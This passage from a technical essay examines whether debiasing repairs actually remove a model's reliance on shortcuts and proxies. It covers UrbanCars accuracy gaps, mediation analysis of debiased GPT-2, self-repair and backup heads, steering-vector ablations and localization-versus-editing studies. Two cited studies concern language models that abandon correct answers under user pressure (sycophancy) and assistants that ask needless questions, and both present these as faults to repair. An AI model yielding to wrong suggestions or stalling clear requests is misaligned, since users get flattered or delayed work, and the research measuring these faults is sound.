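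This is consistent with the omitted-concept formula. Two cues that each agree with the label 95 percent of the time are strongly correlated, so dropping one from a least-squares fit raises the other's coefficient. But when the cues are related only through the label, the refit raises the core's coefficient by the same factor, so the balance between the remaining cue and the core stays the same. Alavi finds the same rescaling for max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary furthest from the training examples.

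Weight can shift between two concepts when they are still related among inputs with the same label. We should expect this in the biographies, where the text predicted gender even with occupation held equal. UrbanCars was designed so that the background and the object are unrelated within each label, so we should expect no shift there if the linear theory holds.

### Reading the UrbanCars numbers again

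The theory predicts that if the background stops mattering and nothing else changes, the model should be equally accurate on images with a misleading object, whichever background they have. That accuracy should be roughly midway between the two old values. We can check this prediction against the earlier results.

The next table converts the gaps into accuracies. Its last row comes from new runs in which Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and tested JTT on it. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy on images where the repaired cue agrees with the label, and the second is the accuracy on images where the cue conflicts with the label.

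| Repair | Cue that still misleads | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBG on background | Object | 86.5 and 29.3 | 56.2 and 56.8 |
| SUBG on object | Background | 82.2 and 28.8 | 32.9 and 30.7 |
| JTT | Object | 88.4 and 37.1 | 75.8 and 75.7 |

Balancing the background more than tripled the object gap. This is almost exactly the increase expected from losing a counterbalance, so the classifier need not have relied more on the object.

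After the object was balanced, both accuracies ended near the bottom of the old range, so the background's influence must have grown relative to the car's. This is possibly because SUBG keeps only about a tenth of the training images. Networks learn the background early, and they may not learn much about cars from so few images.

JTT seems to have made the classifier less sensitive to the object, although the object gap widened from 10.1 to 16.4 points, which looks like amplification. Sensitivity was measured directly by swapping the object in the test images, which changed 18.0 percent of predictions before the repair and 13.7 percent after it. The classifier also seems to have lost the help it got from the background.

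### Tests of the theory

In simulations of the linear model, accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicted in 99.4 percent of 19,200 comparisons. This mostly confirms the algebra, because the simulated data satisfy its assumptions. When only half of the training inputs were edited, the covered shortcuts kept some weight and 35 percent of the predicted losses occurred.

Alavi ran a harder test with deep networks, training them to tell cats from dogs in small images with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95 percent of the time. The experiment covered every combination of shortcuts and measured accuracy on every combination of misleading cues.

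Of the 512 possible changes in accuracy, 72.5 percent were statistically significant, and 97.6 percent of those went in the predicted direction. When a helpful shortcut was covered while another was still misleading, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

The direction of the change alone doesn't show whether weight moved, though, because accuracy would also fall if it moved to the misleading shortcut. Two other results are more informative. The worst group's margin rose each time one more shortcut was covered, which would not happen if the remaining shortcuts absorbed all the lost weight. Subtracting each covered shortcut's measured effect from the old margin also predicted the size of the changes well, with a correlation of 0.85. That leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained, so some weight may have moved.

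A test with bird photographs, where the shortcuts were the background and a watermark, gave similar results. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on images where only the watermark was misleading, and covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9 to 86.2 percent on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.5 percent to 93.4 percent with the background covered, 85.8 percent with the watermark covered, and 98.2 percent with both covered.

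One failed prediction was that covering another shortcut would not matter for images whose misleading cues were already covered. In the cat and dog experiment, the networks lost 8.5 points on such images. Alavi explains that the networks often misjudged the animal from its own features, and that a helpful shortcut had been correcting their predictions.

The earlier experiment with coloured shapes shows a more basic limit of the theory. Size had almost no influence while colour was available but became the main influence once colour was removed, even though the cues were related only through the label. A linear classifier of the kind in the theory would have used all the cues at once, but deep networks often rely on the simplest cue that fits the data, especially when several fit it perfectly.

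The theory also assumes that edits never damage the core feature. Suppose 10 percent of the edits replace an urban car with a country car but keep the old label. For a car with strength 1, these edits reduce agreement with the label from about 73 to 68 percent and lower the car's strength to 0.78. The remaining shortcuts then have more influence relative to the car, although their own weights don't change. In the bird photographs, with only the background covered, a 5 percent rate of such edits lowered the worst group's accuracy from 93.4 to 63.4 percent.

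In tests where an image generator edited only the area outside the main object's outline, it almost never damaged the object, but only 14 to 43 percent of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. Training on generated edits raised accuracy on the worst group in UrbanCars to 72.0 percent, compared with 94.1 percent for exact edits and 20.0 percent for ordinary training.

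### Measurements that separate the explanations

Direct effects can show whether a repaired model shifted its reliance to another cue or only lost a cue that had been offsetting it, which accuracy gaps can't distinguish. Measuring them requires swapping one cue at a time in the same images, before and after the repair, and recording the change in the margin. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) runs separate tests of this kind on UrbanCars, removing one cue while leaving the other unchanged, and reports that its repair corrected the model's reliance on the background more completely than its reliance on the object.

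The next table shows the effect of covering the object when the car again has strength 1, the background 1.5 and the object 1. In the third column, the background gains all of the object's weight. In the fourth, bad edits or a lack of data halve the car's strength. Swapping a cue changes the margin by twice its strength.

| | Before repair | Lost counterbalance | Moved weight | Weakened core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
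| Effect of swapping the object | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of swapping the background | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Effect of swapping the car | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Margin when only the background misleads | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |

The classifier gets the images in the last row wrong after all three repairs, so the accuracy gap is the same. The effect of swapping the background grows only if weight has moved or retraining has multiplied every margin by a common factor. To distinguish these cases, the tester should divide this effect by the effect of swapping the car. The ratio stays at 1.5 if only a counterbalance is gone, and rises if the classifier now relies more on the background relative to the car.

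These effects need to be measured on the margin scale. Swapping the background in an image that has a helpful object lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.62 before the repair and from 0.92 to 0.38 after it, so the effect looks larger even though the weight hasn't changed. Counting changed predictions is no better. On test images with every combination of cues and the car intact, swapping the background changes half of the predictions before the repair and all of them afterwards. Such counts can also miss shortcuts. In a version of the cat and dog experiment with eight shortcuts, measuring margins revealed all eight, but in three of five runs no single swap changed enough predictions for a test to detect, because the other seven shortcuts outweighed the one being swapped.

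When a model shifts weight from a removed concept to another one, this is rerouting only if the removed concept influences the other. Changing the object in an UrbanCars image doesn't change the background, so the object has no effect through the background, however much weight the background gains. The model is just relying more on a different shortcut. Gender, however, influences the proxies that remain in a text after it is removed, so giving them more weight restores part of gender's old effect.

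To detect that, a tester also needs to compare the mediated effect before and after retraining. The tester could start by changing "husband" to "wife" in the same biographies and comparing the effect on both classifiers' margins. If the effect, relative to that of words about the job itself, is larger for the classifier trained without pronouns, then weight has moved to the proxy. If it is the same for both, the remaining gap comes from a path that existed before the repair.

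## Do measurements inside the model show what a repair did?

Comparing a mediated effect before and after retraining can show that a model now relies more on a proxy. That isn't enough on the fourth view, which, unlike the other three, also requires evidence that the concept's influence is gone from the network's components.

### Mediation analysis of a debiased model

*What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) applies mediation analysis to GPT-2 after two repairs for gender bias. The first continues training on Wikipedia text with the gendered words swapped, so that "her study" becomes "his study". The second continues training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and is meant to weaken associations between words. The paper uses Vig and colleagues' measure, the proportional change in the pronoun ratio when "engineer" becomes "woman".

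They also ran two tests that don't involve mediation. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to its opposite. A score of 50 percent means no preference. SEAT measures whether the model's representations of sentences about men are closer to those of sentences about, say, maths than to those of sentences about the arts. A score of zero means no association.

| Measure | Original GPT-2 | Gender-swapped text | Dropout |
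|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 2.865 | 2.046 | 1.858 |
| CrowS-Pairs (%) | 56.87 | 54.96 | 57.63 |
| SEAT, maths (test 7) | −0.023 | 0.862 | 0.850 |
| SEAT, maths (test 7b) | 0.001 | 0.933 | 0.819 |
| SEAT, science (test 8) | −0.223 | 0.501 | 0.486 |

The total effect fell by 29 percent with swapped text and by 35 percent with dropout. But dropout slightly raised the CrowS-Pairs score, and all six SEAT scores rose under both repairs, three of them to statistically significant levels. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that SEAT gives a different result because it uses gendered names, while the repairs target pronouns. They recommend testing a repair with more than one measure of bias.

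The rise in the CrowS-Pairs score from 56.87 to 57.63 percent comes from only two of the 262 sentence pairs in the gender part of the test. The SEAT changes are much larger, but they are nearly the same for two very different repairs. Both repairs involved further training on the same Wikipedia text, which may have caused the rise by itself. Testing a model trained on that text without any repair would show whether it did.

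The total effects also need to be interpreted with care. The overall figure for the original model, 2.865, is lower than those for both male (3.964) and female (30.227) professions, which is impossible for an ordinary average over the two groups. All three figures fell after each repair, so the direction is probably right. But the total effect also reflects the model's usually correct association between women and "she", which a repair could damage.

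Something like this may have happened when Jeoung and Diesner fine-tuned GPT-2 to detect toxic comments. The total effect dropped to 0.122, meaning that replacing "engineer" with "woman" barely changed the pronoun ratio. They interpret the drop as less sensitivity to gender bias. But in the 2020 study, GPT-2 with random weights had a total effect of 0.12 on a similar set of prompts, so the fine-tuned model may just have become worse at choosing pronouns.

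The neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the first two layers, counting the word embeddings, and these layers also changed most after fine-tuning. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that the biased associations may originate there. But the layers with the largest effects would show the largest drop even if every effect in the network shrank by the same proportion. If one layer has an effect of 1.0 and another 0.1, halving both lowers the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.05. Comparing the proportional changes would test whether the repair acted specifically on the first layer.

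The attention heads with the largest effects were in layer 0 in the original model, in layers 1 and 5 after training on swapped text, and in layer 10 after fine-tuning alone. This shift could be rerouting, but it could also be chance, since different search methods identify different heads even within one unchanged model. The study covers only small models and one downstream task, so its results aren't enough to tell which.

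### Self-repair

Researchers also test what a component does by removing it, which is called ablation. They replace its output with zero, its average, or its output on unrelated text, and measure how much the prediction worsens. This test is less direct than it seems, because later components respond to the change and often offset part of the damage.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect, in their sense, is how much its output raises the score of the correct next word without passing through any later component. They define

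self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A tester who looked only at the drop would underestimate the head's own contribution by more than half.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. It was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the prediction improved after a head was removed. One cause is that a model rescales the sum of its components' outputs to a standard size before its last step. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. If the correct word scores 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of that, an amplification of 2 percent gives 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. They estimated that rescaling accounts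 for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair. Some of the rest comes from neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components wrote. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

A well-studied case in GPT-2 shows that ablation can mislead. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads help supply the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals.

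Gong and colleagues find such backups by ablating each of the other heads twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed. A head is probably a backup if ablating it matters much more when the main heads are missing. Ranking heads by this difference identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best ranking based on the intact model scored 0.665. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant head with any method that scores heads one at a time in the intact model.

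A small change after an ablation has at least two possible explanations. The component may never have mattered much, or other components may have made up for its loss. Either could be true of LLaVA's middle language layer.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, later components already respond to the ablated component in the intact model. Ablation only changes what they respond to and does not switch anything on.

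They studied how four language models released before 2025 judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the effect of a statement's truth on the model's verdict.

Let a be a core neuron's value on a statement and a′ its value on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2, and their contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to any value v amounts to a dose

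λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false.

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. The midpoint is 4 and the contrast is −4, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of 2 × 4/(−4) = −2. This replaces the signal that the statement is true with a double-strength signal that it is false. For a pair with values 4.5 and 3.5, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −8. Replacing the neuron's value with an average or with its value on unrelated text also gives each pair a different dose, which the experimenter doesn't choose. This may be one reason self-repair looked so noisy.

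To see how a later unit responds, Ahmad and colleagues use a nested intervention:

1. Run the statement with the core at the chosen dose and record the verdict margin, which is how far the score for the right answer exceeds the score for the wrong one.
2. Run the partner with its own core at the same dose, and store the later unit's value.
3. Repeat the first run with that stored value inserted.

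The drop in the margin between steps 1 and 3 is the later unit's contribution, E. Because the core has the same value in both runs of the statement, the difference isolates the later unit. They find that for doses between −1 and 1, the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with positive γ a relay, because it passes the signal on, and a unit with negative γ a counterweight, because it works against the signal.

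Ablation at a single dose can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on. The next table compares an invented example of each. The counterweight has own = −0.5 and γ = −1.5, and the backup switches on once the core's signal is gone.

| Dose | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −2.0 | −1.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Switched-on backup | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

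The contributions of the counterweight and the backup both rise by 1.5 as the dose falls from 1 to 0, so an ablation study would measure the same amount of compensation for each. At a dose of 0.5, the counterweight's contribution has already risen by 0.75, while the backup's hasn't changed.

The core could influence 81 later directions (single neurons or similarly small units). Of these, 52 counterweights and 16 relays had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9 percent of each direction's range. γ tended to be larger in magnitude for directions that the weights connected more closely to the core (rank correlation 0.73). In the GPT-2 circuit that completes "Mary", seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

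This is good evidence against a sudden switch in most of these units. It is less conclusive about the exact shape of the response, since the two extra doses lie between the fitted ones and another smooth curve might fit equally well. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levels off. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions for promoting or suppressing words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere. They also tested only one kind of question apart from the GPT-2 circuit.

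Their account seems to contradict Gong and colleagues, who describe the backups as dormant until something removes the main heads. The two can both be right about a head whose own part is 1.5 and whose slope is −1.5. In the intact model it contributes 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, and once the core's signal is gone it contributes 1.5, still following the straight line. The rule by which the head responds exists before the ablation, but in one sense that is true of any network with fixed weights, including one with a real switch. It is more informative that the response is gradual and that many of these units visibly oppose the verdict before anyone intervenes.

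### When compensation is rerouting

In self-repair, other components seem to take over from a removed one, so it may look like rerouting. Whether they actually take over depends on what they respond to. In the two invented networks below, a core component adds 1.0 to a score when the applicant is a man, and a repair removes that component.

| | With a counterweight | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
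| Core, before the repair | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Other component, before | −0.4 | 0 |
| Effect of gender, before | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Other component, after | 0 | +0.4 |
| Effect of gender, after | 0 | 0.4 |

Removing the core lowers the score by 0.6 in both networks, although the core contributed 1.0, so self-repair is 0.4 in each. The counterweight got its information about gender only from the core, so in that network changing the applicant's gender no longer changes the score, and nothing has been rerouted. In the other network, the backup gets this information from elsewhere, and gender now affects the score along a path that carried nothing before, which is rerouting by any reasonable definition. An ablation study that measures only self-repair can't distinguish the two cases, but they can be distinguished by changing the applicant's gender in the repaired network.

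If the straight-line law holds, the ablation itself produces some of the apparent rerouting. At a dose of 0, the term γλ disappears and a later unit keeps only its own part, unchanged. At a dose of −2, the counterweight responds to a reversed signal that the ablation created. A tester might see the counterweight supporting the original answer and conclude that it had taken over from the core.

A second mistake is to infer rerouting from a path's share of the effect. In the four models, giving the core its partner's value left 43 to 47 percent of the total effect. That remainder is the whole effect after the intervention, so the other paths' share has roughly doubled even if none of them carries more than before. A tester has to show that a path's effect grew in absolute terms before calling the effect rerouted.

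The law also describes a network with fixed weights. Retraining can change γ, as it can change the weight on a proxy, so slopes measured before retraining may not predict the result. Ahmad and colleagues found the same kind of response in their models before instruction training, which suggests that it can persist through further training. A tester would still have to measure the slopes again after a repair.

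### What a signal contains and what it passes through

Another common way to remove a concept is to delete a direction from the model's activations. If the biased behaviour then disappears, this does not necessarily show that the behaviour consisted of that concept. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample.

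The researchers steered four language models towards or away from risk by adding a direction to the activations, and measured how the models' answers to personality and risk questionnaires changed. The answers might have changed for superficial reasons, for example because the direction made the models favour large numbers or agree with any statement. So they built twelve directions for such surface cues and removed them in two ways.

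- When they removed the twelve directions from the added vector before using it, 64 to 66 percent of the steering effect remained.
- When they removed them from the model's activations at every layer and word, the effect vanished. The median share remaining was −0.11, compared with 0.99 after removing twelve random directions.

A network with two numbers shows how both results can be true. Suppose the added vector is (1, 0), where the first number stands for risk and the second for choosing a high rating. The next layer adds the first number to the second, giving (1, 1), and the answer depends only on the second. Removing the second number from the added vector changes nothing, because it is already zero there, but removing it from every layer reduces the answer to zero, because risk affects the answer only through the rating.

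Removing surface content from a vector therefore tests whether the vector contains it, while removing that content from the model tests whether the vector's effect depends on it. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the vectors don't contain the surface content but affect the answer through it. The vectors probably did contain some of it, though, since they lost about a third of their effect in the first test. By contrast, vectors built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" lost 68 percent of their effect on the models' behaviour in gambling tasks in the first test, so most of that effect came from surface cues.

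The researchers caution that removing the twelve directions in the second test also changed the answers of models they hadn't steered, so it may simply have disrupted the models' ability to fill in a questionnaire. The same could happen to a hiring model. If deleting a "gender" direction removes the gap between men and women, the direction may have carried gender, or the model may have needed it to tell any two applicants apart. In the latter case, no one would notice the damage until the model failed a check of its ordinary accuracy.

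Removing directions one at a time can also hide how much they matter together. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people kept an average of 72 percent of their effect on the questionnaires when the researchers removed what the vectors shared with one other group. The vectors kept only 7 percent (interval −11 to 25) when the researchers removed what they shared with all the other groups at once.

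### Does a large indirect effect show where to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that the best place for a repair is the components that mediation analysis finds to carry an effect. They studied facts stored in GPT-J, a language model from 2021. They added noise to the model's representation of the subject in a sentence such as "Paris is located in", restored one set of layers to its original values, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. This recovery is an indirect effect, measured relative to the noisy sentence. They then used an editing method called ROME to write a false fact into one layer at a time.

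Across 652 facts, the indirect effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the indirect effect raised this to 94.8 percent. This may be partly because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But the indirect effect also never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent with other editing methods or other goals, such as erasing a fact.

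Later tests have used newer models and behaviours other than recalling facts. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) starts from the same doubt and tests whether signals inside a model can be used to predict the result of an intervention. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) ran what may be the most relevant experiment for repairs. Their language models acted as assistants that asked needless questions, such as which draft to send when there was only one. In each of five models, they found a layer where changing the activations along one direction usually made the assistant act instead of asking. Using the same corrections each time, they then trained a small set of added weights either only in the layers around that one or in all layers.

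An edit passed if it at least halved the need for a supervisor to step in and left useful questions and general ability mostly intact.

| Model | Needless questions stopped by changing activations | Passes, edit near the located layer | Passes, edit in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
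| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The located layers had a strong causal effect in every model, but editing there was reliably better only in Qwen. In Gemma and Mistral-Nemo, the local edit made the assistant stop asking most or all questions, including necessary ones. Some of the failures may be due to the local edit having fewer trainable weights. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules in advance to predict where a local edit would work, one based on the geometry of the directions and one on the depth of the layer. Both rules failed, and they decided not to fit a third.

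*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) reports a similar gap for sign errors in algebra and calculus. In five models, 70 to 100 percent of the wrong signs showed up most strongly in the last quarter of the network. Subtracting a "minus" direction there reversed between 4 and 93 percent of the wrong minus signs, depending on the model and task. Phi-4's errors were the most consistently located, but the subtraction reversed the smallest share of them, about 4 percent on both tasks. Around fifteen of Phi-4's layers contributed to the sign, and removing all their contributions lowered a typical lead of 17.8 by only 1.34.

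Their measure of location is crude because it records only where the preference for a sign peaks, and "the last quarter of the network" could hardly distinguish one model from another. Their explanation is also doubtful. They suggest that layers that always push towards a minus are easy to override, while layers that amplify the sign the model has already chosen are hard to override. But Llama-3.3-70B, their clearest example of amplification, was easier to change than Qwen-2.5-72B, their clearest example of the fixed push. Phi-4 was hard to change here but was the easiest model to change in the experiment with needless questions, so the difficulty seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

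Routes can vary just as much in how concentrated they are. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), removing a single attention connection eliminated 94 percent of an effect in one algebra task, but no single component accounted for more than 24 percent in a closely related task.

### The reply from defenders of tracing

Hase and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing tracing from editing. Tracing finds where information flows when the model works normally, while editing aims to find where a change would best alter the output. A poor edit therefore doesn't show that the tracing was wrong. For example, a later layer might override a fact without having stored it.

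This defends tracing as a description, but it gives up the idea that a successful edit confirms the description. It also doesn't help someone who wanted to use tracing to choose the repair.

Defenders can also say that many of the failures come from incomplete tracing. Ablating one head at a time, at an unknown dose, will miss components that back up or counteract that head. Methods for finding these components now exist and work better than single ablations. This is a fair point, but every improvement so far needs a known starting set of components, and no method can guarantee that it has found every route.

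There is better evidence that directions inside a model can cause biased behaviour and help reduce it. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when, for example, the user suggests a wrong one. They subtracted a direction for the bias at a strength that kept at least 90 percent of the answers that had stayed correct. This restored only 7 to 20 percent of the lost answers in five model families, but a random direction restored less than 5 percent.

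Even a direction with a strong effect may not represent the fault that someone wants to repair. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the "minus" direction also broke 95 percent of the correct minus signs in the algebra task and none of the correct plus signs, because the direction encoded "minus" rather than "wrong". Subtracting a direction for "male" could similarly break predictions where "male" is correct.

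The needless questions provide the strongest case for measuring inside the model. Zavattari and colleagues found that in four of the five models, the activations already distinguished clear requests from ambiguous ones, even when the assistant went on to ask. In the two models where they tested it, changing this internal representation had almost no effect on the decision to ask. The obvious repair, training the assistant to tell clear requests from ambiguous ones, would therefore probably have done little for those two models. This would have been hard to learn from the questions alone, because an assistant that mistook clear requests for ambiguous ones might ask them too.

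They also used this finding to build a repair for Qwen that changes the activations only when the model represents a request as clear but is about to ask a question anyway. On three sets of 200 new requests, failures fell from 86–95 per set to 16–24, while telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions did not help. They used measurements inside the model to decide what to change and when, but they still had to count the assistant's mistakes on new requests to find out whether the repair worked.
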